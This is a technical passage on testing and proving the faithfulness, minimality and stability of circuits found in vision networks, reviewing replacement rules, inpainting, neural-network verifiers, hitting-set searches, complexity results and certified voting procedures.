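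Replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another image gives it a value that it really takes. But the replacement also carries information about the other image, so an activation from a photograph of a horse may add evidence for "horse". Researchers therefore usually average over many source images. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* replaces activations with their means instead, but reports that in early experiments, drawing replacements from other training text was a much harder test.

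The choice of replacement values can change whether a circuit is judged faithful. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small vision networks, mostly convolutional ones, by replacing activations outside the circuit with either zeros or means. They then used proofs that cover a continuous range of inputs to check whether the logits stayed within tolerance for every replacement value in the range. On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of the circuits found with zeros and 33.3% of those found with means passed. Across all four datasets, the pass rates were between 33% and 63%. The test is severe, since one bad combination of values is enough to fail a circuit, but the results show that many circuits depended on the replacement used to find them.

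In language models the differences can be even larger:

- *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using activations from altered prompts and then retested some of them with means. On a task involving code documentation, two models' circuits scored 0.00 and a third model's scored 0.92.
- Bayat Makou and colleagues added the same kind of extra connections to a small circuit under three replacement rules. In their largest model, accuracy rose by 0.76 with activations from altered inputs, 0.14 with means and 0.004 with zeros.

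These sizes don't carry over to convolutional networks, where zero is a more natural value for a ReLU channel. But a faithfulness score is still hard to interpret without knowing the replacement rule, and a convincing result should hold under at least two such rules.

### Painting the object out

Žukowska et al. call their method of painting out the object Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). One model outlines the object, and another replaces it with plausible background. They use an existing dataset of ImageNet photographs edited this way, with 128 correctly classified images per class.

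Vi-CD then goes through a vision transformer's connections one at a time. It switches each connection to its value on the edited photograph and removes it from the circuit if the effect on the target logit is small enough. On one transformer, the resulting circuits had near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Žukowska et al. select connections by the logit but judge the circuit by accuracy, so the search doesn't directly optimise the final score.

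The idea transfers easily to kernels, because each term in a filter's sum can come from a different version of the photograph:

$$A_c = \sum_{k \in C} w_{c,k} * A_k(x) \;+\; \sum_{k \notin C} w_{c,k} * A_k(\tilde{x}) \;+\; b_c$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $\tilde{x}$ is the edited one, and $C$ contains the kernels in the circuit. A ResNet would also need a rule for the shortcut connections. Both photographs have the same layout, so early activations away from the object hardly change, and the biases and normalisation receive signals of realistic size. However, the mixture of two photographs can still produce a combination of activations that no single photograph would.

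The drawback is that the edited photograph keeps its background. If a zebra stands on a savanna, every connection outside the circuit still carries information about the savanna. A connection that carries only background has the same value in the original and edited photographs, so removing it changes nothing and Vi-CD leaves it out. Žukowska et al. intend this, because they want circuits for objects. But if the edited photograph still gives "zebra" a logit of 6 and the original gives 10, the circuit only has to add the remaining 4. A network that recognises zebras mainly by their surroundings could therefore have a small, accurate zebra circuit that omits the main reason for its answer. Replacing the values of removed connections with their means over many different photographs would be a better way to find that reason.

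### Controls for a convincing test

A good score is convincing only if the test uses held-out images, images of other classes, and random subnetworks of the same size. The test must also run both the subnetwork alone and the full network without it, and the subnetwork must consist of exactly the parts that the search selected.

Many studies of transformers break that last requirement by selecting individual connections but then keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of a small language-model circuit by 0.22 to 0.85. The equivalent mistake in VGG-16 would be to select a few dozen kernels leaving 51 channels and then test with all 51 × 512 = 26,112 kernels leaving those channels.

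A subnetwork can fit the peculiarities of the images used to find it, and testing it on held-out images helps detect this. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted language-model circuits from 1,000 examples and tested them on 200 others. A researcher who also tunes the subnetwork's size needs a third set, which Bayat Makou and colleagues had.

Testing a deer subnetwork on images of other classes shows whether it classifies those as deer too. Žukowska et al. measured accuracy only on the target class, so their test, like the first one by Hu and colleagues, doesn't check this. Removal tests also need a comparison with other classes, because removing another class's subnetwork may lower accuracy on the target class almost as much. When Li and Subramani removed a task's own circuit, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed the circuits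 of other tasks. With a different scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. These circuits consisted of large components, and circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Subnetworks in a convolutional network could also lack specificity, because all classes share the early edge detectors.

Average accuracy across classes can understate a unit's importance, since the unit may matter a great deal to a few classes and little to the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore recorded both the overall fall in accuracy and the largest fall for any single class.

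Random subnetworks of equal size show how much damage any removal of that size would do. Li and Subramani build this comparison into their measure of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If the full model scores 0.70, removing random parts leaves 0.60 and removing the circuit leaves 0.20, the necessity is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.70, or 0.57. The random parts come from outside the circuit and are of the same types as the parts in it. Random channels should be matched layer by layer, and ideally by activity. One random draw can be unusual, so Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 draws, and every circuit beat all of them.

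The random control can change how impressive a result looks. Žukowska et al. used circuits for weapons to make an image model less likely to match harmless photographs with captions that contained inserted weapon words. Weakening the weapon signal along the assault-rifle circuit cut the rate of these matches from 11.68% to 5.15%, while weakening it along random connections cut the rate to 9.09%. About 40% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit, but the remaining 60% is reasonable evidence that the circuit matters.

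Testing a subnetwork in isolation and removing it from the full network can also give different results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. One set performed very well with the other heads set to zero, which by itself would have made the set look essential, but removing it from the full model did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads did the same work, or that zeroing them had removed interference.

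Removing parts one at a time is also unreliable when other parts can take over their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup attention heads in a small language model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 when the removed head's output was replaced with zeros, and 0.753 when it was replaced with a mean. A ranking that accounted for joint removal scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacement rules tried. A test on a convolutional network should remove channels in groups as well as one at a time.

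## Proving faithfulness and minimality

The tests described so far run a subnetwork on a finite set of images. Hadad and colleagues point out that a subnetwork can match the full network on all of these images but stop matching when the pixels change by an amount too small to see. Testing more images can't rule this out, because each image has infinitely many possible small variations. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. Verification gives guarantees that sampling can't, but so far only for very small networks.

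### Agreement over a region

A circuit $C$ is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every image $z$ in a region $Z$:

$$\big\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the circuit, and $\overline{C}$ is the set of units outside the circuit. $\alpha$ holds the fixed values that replace those units' activations (zeros in these experiments). The region contains every image that is within a radius $\epsilon$ of one of a few example images at every pixel.

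In the earlier four-unit network, checking a range of inputs rules out a circuit that passes at a single input. With both inputs at 1, keeping $a_2$ and $b_1$ gives the right output, and so does keeping $a_1$ and $b_2$, although $b_2$ was dead in the full network. When each input can vary by up to 0.1, the full network and the circuit with $a_2$ and $b_1$ both still output $x_2$. The other circuit outputs $x_1$, so it is wrong by 0.2 when $x_1$ is 1.1 and $x_2$ is 0.9, and it fails if the tolerance is 0.1.

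But it would pass with a tolerance of 0.2 or a radius of 0.05. A proof of input robustness therefore excludes a false path only if the region is large enough and the tolerance small enough. Enlarging the region also changes which circuits are adequate. If the inputs can vary by 0.5, $b_2$ becomes active in part of the region, and the circuit with $a_2$ and $b_1$ is wrong by up to 0.5. Only the full network then stays within 0.1.

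### How a verifier compares two networks

A verifier receives a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of "unsafe" outputs. It either proves that no permitted input leads to an unsafe output, finds one that does, or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which won the latest annual contest for verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

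α,β-CROWN calculates limits on what each unit can do anywhere in the region. In the four-unit network with a radius of 0.1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The input to $b_2$, which is $a_1 - 2a_2$, must then lie between −1.3 and −0.7, so $b_2$ is dead throughout the region. With a radius of 0.5, the limits are −2.5 and 0.5, and $b_2$ could be on or off. The verifier first encloses the unit's ReLU between straight lines, which is fast but may give limits too wide to settle the question. If so, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off. Each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, which is why verification can take so long.

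Verifiers usually examine one network at a time, but checking input robustness requires comparing two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a "siamese encoding", which joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The combined network outputs both sets of logits, and the verifier checks the difference between them.

A verifier can bound the difference between the full network and the circuit more tightly if it expresses both outputs in terms of the same input. In the four-unit network with a radius of 0.1, the full network and the circuit with $a_2$ and $b_1$ each output something between 0.9 and 1.1. Based on those ranges alone, the outputs could differ by as much as 0.2. Expressed in terms of the shared input, both outputs equal $x_2$, so the difference is zero.

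Ladner and colleagues describe VNN-LIB 2.0, a new standard format for verification problems that can refer to several networks at once and might make the combined network unnecessary. They also note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A circuit that meets the tolerance by a tiny margin in the proof could therefore exceed it when run.

### Every replacement value in a range

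Input robustness fixes the values of the removed units and varies the image. Patching robustness does the reverse:

$$\big\| f_C(x_j \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \big\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in H_{\overline{C}}(Z)$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the example images, and $H_{\overline{C}}(Z)$ is the set of activations that the units outside the circuit take on images in $Z$. The combined network now has two inputs. A full copy processes an image $z$ from the region, while the circuit processes $x_j$ and receives the activations of the units outside it from the full copy. A version with three copies proves both kinds of robustness at once.

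The replacement values come from images very close to $x_j$, so they may differ little from the original activations. If the replacements in the four-unit network come from inputs within 0.1 of the original, the circuit with $a_1$ and $b_2$ passes at a tolerance of 0.1, because $b_1$, which is outside the circuit, still contributes between 0.9 and 1.1 to the output. The empty circuit passes for the same reason. With a radius of 0.2, both fail, while the circuit with $a_2$ and $b_1$ still passes. Patching robustness over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is sufficient, because the removed units still carry most of their information about the image.

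### Sampled and proved circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small networks. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet with 72 filters. Another convolutional network, with 48 filters, recognises German traffic signs from a dataset called GTSRB. The TaxiNet network has eight filters and predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. The MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, is fully connected and has 34 neurons. (The paper gives 31, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

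For each circuit, they used three images on which the network was correct or, for TaxiNet, close to correct. In classification, all three came from the same class. They started with the full network and worked backwards from the last layer, trying each unit once and removing it only if the smaller circuit passed the test. The sampling version tested the circuit only on the three images, while the other version required a proof for the regions around them. They then used the verifier to check whether the sampled circuits were robust over the same regions.

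| Network | Sampled: units kept | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Proved: units kept | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72 filters) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (34 neurons) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (48 filters) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (8 filters) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On MNIST, the proof mostly added neurons to the sampled circuit. Compared with the sampled circuit for the same images, a proved circuit had on average 4.1 extra neurons and lacked 0.8.

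The low pass rates probably make the sampled circuits look less faithful than they are. Greedy removal continues as long as the error stays within the tolerance, so the final error on the example images tends to be close to the limit. If a circuit's logit is off by 1.95 on an example and the tolerance is 2, a tiny change to the pixels can make it fail without changing its behaviour much. A fairer comparison would have given the sampling version a stricter tolerance or tested it on altered images during the search.

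The choice of measure also affects the result. In another MNIST experiment, the circuit only had to keep half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. By this measure, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons. The proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, so the guarantee more than doubled circuit size.

In the main classification experiments, the tolerance applied only to the logit of the correct class. It was 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for GTSRB. Suppose the correct class is "deer" and the full network gives it a logit of 10 and "horse" a logit of 6. A circuit that gives "deer" 9 and "horse" 12 would pass with a tolerance of 2, even though it predicts "horse". When Hadad and colleagues instead required every logit to stay within 4 on MNIST, the proved circuits needed 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

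The regions are small too. The radius for CIFAR-10 was 0.015, which is about four of the 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For GTSRB it was 0.001. Larger regions required much larger circuits:

| MNIST radius | Sampled circuits that were robust | Neurons in the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 |

At a radius of 0.05, the proved circuits kept about 85% of the network, and with TaxiNet a radius of just 0.01 required an average of 7.9 of the eight filters. The proved circuits therefore need few extra units only when the regions are small. Each circuit is also proved only for the regions around three photographs, so the proofs don't extend to other images of the same class.

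The results for patching robustness are similar. Many circuits found with zeros or means fail for other replacement values, but circuits proved robust are at most slightly larger.

| Network | Zeros: kept | Zeros: robust | Means: kept | Means: robust | Proved: kept | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
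| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network. One likely reason is that the tolerance was 0.1 here instead of 2. The verifier did not finish checking the zero and mean circuits in 31% of CIFAR-10 cases, which the percentages exclude. On MNIST, the proved circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05, as expected if a narrow range of replacements removes little information.

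Computing time is the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. Producing a proved CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes for input robustness and 90 minutes for patching robustness. Trying to remove each of VGG-16's 4,224 channels once would take more than two days if each attempt used the full 45 seconds allowed for the small networks. Each proof would also be much harder, so many would probably hit that limit. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

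Even a proof that took little compute would cover only the outputs. It wouldn't explain what the 19 filters of a CIFAR-10 circuit detect or how they work together. For one altered photograph of a bird, the researchers examined the filters that the proved circuit had and the sampled circuit lacked. The extra filter in the first layer responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was, while the three filters shared by both circuits did not. The researchers suggest that this extra filter stabilises the signal, but they didn't remove it to test this.

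### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Input and patching robustness set a standard that a circuit has to meet, but the full network always meets it, so the search also needs a definition of "small". Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one particular unit makes it unfaithful.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single unit makes it unfaithful.
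- It is subset-minimal if no smaller selection of its units is faithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer units.

They illustrate these with a network of six parts and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network combines the parts by XOR (written $\oplus$), which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two identical parts therefore cancel out:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

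In the full network, $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and $v_6$ is always 0, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Circuit | Why it outputs $x_2$ | Strictest kind of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | it equals $x_2$ | cardinal |
| $v_2, v_4$ | $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ | subset |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel | local |
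| all six | both pairs cancel | quasi |

The circuit containing only $v_1$ is as small as possible, because an empty circuit always outputs 0. The pair $v_2$ and $v_4$ is subset-minimal, because neither part works alone, but it is twice the size of $v_1$. In the three-part circuit, removing $v_1$ makes the output 0, and removing either $v_2$ or $v_3$ makes it $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Removing any one part therefore breaks the circuit, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ does not.

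The circuit $v_1$ to $v_5$, which the paper mistakenly gives as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is locally minimal because removing any one of the five breaks it. Removing $v_1$ leaves 0, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ leaves $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing $v_4$ or $v_5$ leaves $x_1$. The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing $v_1$ breaks it but removing $v_6$ doesn't.

### Removing units one at a time

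Greedy removal, used in the experiments above, tests each of the $n$ units once. Its exhaustive variant repeats this over the remaining units until a full pass removes none. Removing any one unit from the final circuit must then fail the test, so the circuit is locally minimal.

On the XOR network, both procedures remove $v_6$ and then keep the other five parts, regardless of the order in which they try the parts. The same can happen in a convolutional network if one channel adds 5 to the "deer" logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 5, so a search that tries them separately may keep both.

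Binary search needs far fewer tests. It puts the units in a list and tests the circuit that remains after removing the first half. If this circuit is faithful, the search next removes more of the list, and otherwise it removes less. It stops when it finds a faithful circuit that becomes unfaithful if the next unit in the list is also removed. That unit is a known breaking point, so the circuit is quasi-minimal.

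If the XOR parts are in the order $v_6$ to $v_1$, binary search first removes $v_6$, $v_5$ and $v_4$, which leaves a faithful circuit. It then tries to remove $v_3$ too, fails, and returns $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Although binary search has the weakest guarantee and runs only two tests here, it finds a smaller circuit than greedy removal because it removes $v_4$ and $v_5$ together. If the order is reversed, however, both tests fail and it returns the full network.

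| Procedure | Most tests for $n$ units | For 72 filters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 7 | quasi-minimal |
| greedy removal | $n$ | 72 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| exhaustive greedy removal | $n(n+1)/2$ | 2,628 | locally minimal |

The number of tests matters because each one may require a proof. At the CIFAR-10 experiment's average of about 41 seconds per removal, 2,628 tests would take about 30 hours.

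### When greedy removal is enough

Greedy removal has a much stronger guarantee if adding units to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity. The XOR example lacks it, because adding $v_2$ to the faithful circuit $v_1$ makes it unfaithful.

With monotonicity, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one. Some unit would then be in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the search tried to remove that unit, the remaining units would have included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they would have been faithful. The search would therefore have removed the unit, which contradicts its being in the final circuit.

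Replacing missing activations with fixed values does not guarantee monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, and if two further conditions are met. The replacement values must come from a region at least as large as the input region, and any mixture of activations from different images in that region must be one that a single image could produce.

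The proof works because adding a unit to a faithful circuit creates no new cases to check. While the unit is outside the circuit, the output must stay within tolerance for every permitted replacement of its activation. Once the unit is added, its activation is computed instead, and the two conditions ensure that the computed value was already one of the permitted replacements.

The mixture condition is hard to satisfy because later units depend on earlier ones. In the four-unit network, $b_1$ always equals $a_2$, so no input can combine an $a_2$ of 1 with a $b_1$ of 0.9. The condition fails even in this tiny network, and it is unlikely to hold in a trained one. In their minimality experiments, Hadad and colleagues made the replacement region slightly larger than the input region (a radius of 0.012 against 0.01), but they don't show that the condition holds. The circuits may still be subset-minimal,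 but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Blocking sets

Subset-minimal circuits can still be larger than necessary, as with $v_2$ and $v_4$. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to look for the smallest circuit. Under monotonicity, a blocking set is any group of units whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful.

Suppose a network recognises deer with two interchangeable head channels, A and B, which both need an edge channel, E. A circuit is faithful here if it still outputs "deer". Removing E alone breaks the network, and so does removing A and B together, so {E} and {A, B} are blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set. Otherwise it would be part of a broken network, which is impossible under monotonicity because adding units to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The smallest sets that meet this requirement, {E, A} and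 {E, B}, are the smallest faithful circuits.

Mathematicians call such a selection a minimum hitting set. Finding one is also NP-hard in general, but existing solvers often do it quickly. The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove each unit from the full network by itself and record the ones whose removal breaks it.
2. Find the smallest set of units that includes at least one member of every recorded blocking set.
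3. Test whether this set is a faithful circuit. If it is, no smaller faithful circuit exists, and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, repeat the process with pairs of units, then triples, and so on, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set.

In the deer example, the first round finds {E} and tests E alone, which fails. The second round finds {A, B} and tests E and A together, which succeeds. If the search has to stop early, the size of its last hitting set is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

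Blocking sets also reveal the backups that a minimal circuit hides. Here, {A, B} shows that B can replace A.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network with 50 images, testing groups of up to three neurons. None of the circuits from the other procedures was smaller than the lower bound from the hitting sets. Some of the greedy circuits matched the bound, and some hitting sets were themselves faithful circuits. If monotonicity holds, these circuits are the smallest possible. Binary search was fastest but produced larger circuits than greedy removal, and the hitting-set method was slowest. In one case the search removed every neuron, because even the empty circuit passed. The researchers left this case out of the results.

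The number of groups grows quickly with the number of units. Testing all groups of up to three could take up to 6,579 tests for 34 neurons, 62,268 for the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network, and more than 12 billion for the channels of VGG-16. Unlike the steps of greedy removal, the tests within a round can run in parallel, but the 14 processes the researchers used would still be far too few for VGG-16.

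### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

A better algorithm may not solve this problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with the size of a fully connected network. The results extend to convolutional networks in general, since a convolution on a one-pixel grid is the same as a fully connected layer.

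Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input, although a proposed circuit can be checked quickly by running it on that input. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because it means ruling out a mismatch on every input. They argue that this gap in difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail outside it.

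The problem remains hard even when both the network's depth and the circuit's size are small. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, and allowing a small chance of error doesn't change this. Finding a small blocking set, essentially a group of units that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, is also NP-hard.

These are worst-case results, so the search could be easier in trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They leave open whether allowing some error in the output, as Hadad and colleagues do, would make the search easier.

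A quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, by contrast, is quick to find. Adolfi and colleagues note that common methods of removing one component at a time are well suited to this easier problem, which may be why they often produce useful circuits without finding the smallest. The guarantee that greedy removal finds a subset-minimal circuit is consistent with the hardness results because it depends on monotonicity, the circuit may not be the smallest, and each test requires a proof that can be NP-hard to find.

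Checking for backups means deciding whether a prediction survives every possible removal of up to $k$ units from a given group. This too is hard in general, but Adolfi and colleagues show that it is feasible when the group is small. Testing every combination of ten suspected backup channels on one image takes only 1,024 runs.

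## Whether the same subnetwork is found again

Hadad and colleagues prove facts about a circuit that a search has already found, but they do not establish whether the search would have found the same circuit from different example images. If replacing two or three photographs of crocodiles changes which channels are in the crocodile circuit, the circuit partly reflects those photographs rather than how the network recognises crocodiles.

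This can easily happen when a method ranks units by their average score. Suppose the method can add one more unit to a circuit, and it scores two filters on three photographs of crocodiles. A filter that detects scales scores 4, 4 and 4. A filter that detects birds scores 1, 1 and 9, because the third photograph also has a bird in it. The averages are 4 and 3.7, so the method adds the scales filter. If the first photograph is replaced with another that has a bird in it, and the bird filter scores 9 on that one too, its average rises to 6.3 and the method adds it instead.

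Anani and colleagues try to solve this problem with a procedure that works with any discovery method. It keeps only the units that the method selects consistently when some of the images are missing. They also prove that a small change to the set of images can't reverse those selections.

### Voting with some of the images missing

The main experiments use ResNet-101 and 50 ImageNet photographs of each class. The units are the 3,840 channels at the outputs of the network's four main stages. The underlying discovery method scores every channel on every image, averages the scores, and keeps the top share of each layer. Certification then works as follows:

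1. Delete each image with probability 0.6, which leaves 20 of the 50 on average.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining images and record which units it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Certify a unit as "in" if the method selected it in clearly more than 95% of the runs, and as "out" if it did so in clearly fewer than 5%. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the units that the procedure certifies for inclusion. If the method selects the scales filter in 995 runs and the bird filter in 620, the procedure includes the scales filter and abstains on the bird filter, whereas a simple majority vote would include both.

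The margin has to be clear because 1,000 runs give only an estimate. A unit that the method would select 94% of the time in the long run could receive 955 votes by luck. For a single unit, limiting the risk of a false certification to 0.001 would require 971 votes. But each of the 3,840 units is another chance for a false certification, so Anani and colleagues divide the permitted risk by the number of units. This standard adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement to 982 votes and keeps the risk of even one false certification in the whole circuit to at most 0.001. They use a separate batch of runs to decide beforehand whether to test each unit for "in" or "out", so that the same votes aren't used both to choose the answer and to confirm it.

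Running the discovery method 1,000 times from scratch took about 17 minutes per class. However, a channel's score on one image doesn't depend on which other images are in the set, so the researchers computed each score once and repeated only the averaging. Certification then took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary circuit. This shortcut requires separate scores for each image, so a method that fits one set of gates to a whole class, like the one by Wang, Hu and Su, would probably need 1,000 full searches.

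### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for a limited number of edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. This number is called the certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\tau$ is the required share of votes, $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting an image, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the radius is 1. The main results for image classifiers therefore guarantee stability against a single edit to a set of 50 images.

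The formula comes from bounding how many runs an edit can change. If someone replaces one photograph, the 60% of runs that delete it give the same result as before, so at most 40% can change. A unit that was selected in more than 95% of the runs will still be selected in more than 55%, a majority. Two edits could change up to $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of the runs and lower the unit's share to 31%. In general, the unit keeps its majority after $r$ edits as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}) \ge 0.5$, and solving this for $r$ gives the formula.

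Anani and colleagues' proof establishes only that each certified unit keeps its majority after a permitted edit, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. Suppose a certain photograph is included in 40% of runs, and the method selects a unit in all of those runs and in 98% of the others. The unit's overall share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.988, which is enough for certification. If the photograph is replaced by one that always excludes the unit, the share falls to 0.588. The unit still has a majority, but the procedure would abstain on it if repeated on the edited set, and the unit would drop out of the circuit. Units on which the procedure originally abstained have no guarantee, so some of them could enter. A single edit can't turn a unit certified as in the circuit into one certified as out, or the reverse.

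A larger radius requires deleting more images. At the same threshold, a radius of 5 requires deleting about 89% of them, which leaves only five or six out of 50. For circuits of a fixed target size, accuracy dropped sharply once the radius went past about 3, and the procedure abstained on a growing share of units, rising towards 50 to 75%. Using more images solves this problem. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits were still more accurate than ordinary ones on every dataset tested. The guarantee also covers a larger share of the set, since 59 edits are about 6% of 1,000 images, while one edit is 2% of 50.

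Stability is not evidence of faithfulness. A method that ranked channels by the size of their weights, without using the images, would select the same channels in all 1,000 runs and get a perfect certificate. Hamblin and colleagues found that this kind of ranking produces poor circuits, so a certificate's usefulness depends on the discovery method.

### Circuits that outperform the network

To test each class's circuit, Anani and colleagues set every channel outside it to zero and measured the share of that class's images that the remaining network still classified correctly. Circuit-class accuracy is the average of this share over 100 randomly chosen classes. They also tested the same circuits on three sets of harder images: ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong; OOD-CV, which shows objects in unusual settings and covers only six of the classes;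 and blurred images from ImageNet-C.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Channels kept | Certified circuit | Channels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34.2% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 40% | 93% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% | 70% | 92% | 41.6% |

The figures are for the size at which each kind of circuit was most accurate on the test images, which overstates the accuracy of both kinds. Certified circuits also beat a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold helps beyond averaging. But the large gains depend on the scoring method. The table uses relevance scores, which measure how much each channel contributes to the answer. When the researchers scored channels by activation instead, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 80% to 82%, and on ImageNet-A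 from 20% to 36%. In a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

Another weakness of the ImageNet result is that the researchers found and tested each circuit on the same 50 images. The random deletions don't create a held-out set, since every image is used in some of the votes. This problem doesn't affect the ImageNet-A and OOD-CV results, because those datasets contain different photographs.

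A more basic problem is that a faithful circuit should make about the same mistakes as the full network, so it should also score about 7% on ImageNet-A. A circuit that scores 94% must disagree with the network on at least 87% of the images, so it can't be reproducing the computation behind the network's answers. Such circuits may still be useful for other purposes.

The accuracy is probably high because each circuit is tested on images of only one class. Suppose the full network misclassifies a photograph of a deer, with a logit of 5 for "deer" and 6 for "horse". Removing the horse detectors corrects the answer without making the network any better at recognising deer. On a photograph of a horse, the same removal could lower the "horse" logit from 9 to 1 and leave "deer" ahead with 2. Circuit-class accuracy includes the improvement on the deer but not the error on the horse, so a circuit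 that called every image a deer would score 100%, as it would on Hu and colleagues' first test.

An earlier version of the paper did test how many images from all the other classes each circuit classified correctly. The full network got 83% right, the ordinary circuits 67% and the certified circuits 1%. Anani and colleagues treat a low figure as a sign that the circuit is specific to its class, reasoning that a crocodile circuit does not have to recognise goldfish.

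But this measure has the same flaw. A circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would get the best possible result, 100% on crocodiles and 0% on other images. The certified circuits' 96% and 1% (in that version) are close to this, but a circuit that spreads its mistakes over hundreds of other classes could also produce those scores. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often the crocodile circuit labels a goldfish, for example, as a crocodile, the kind of error that Yu and colleagues reported for their single-class detectors.

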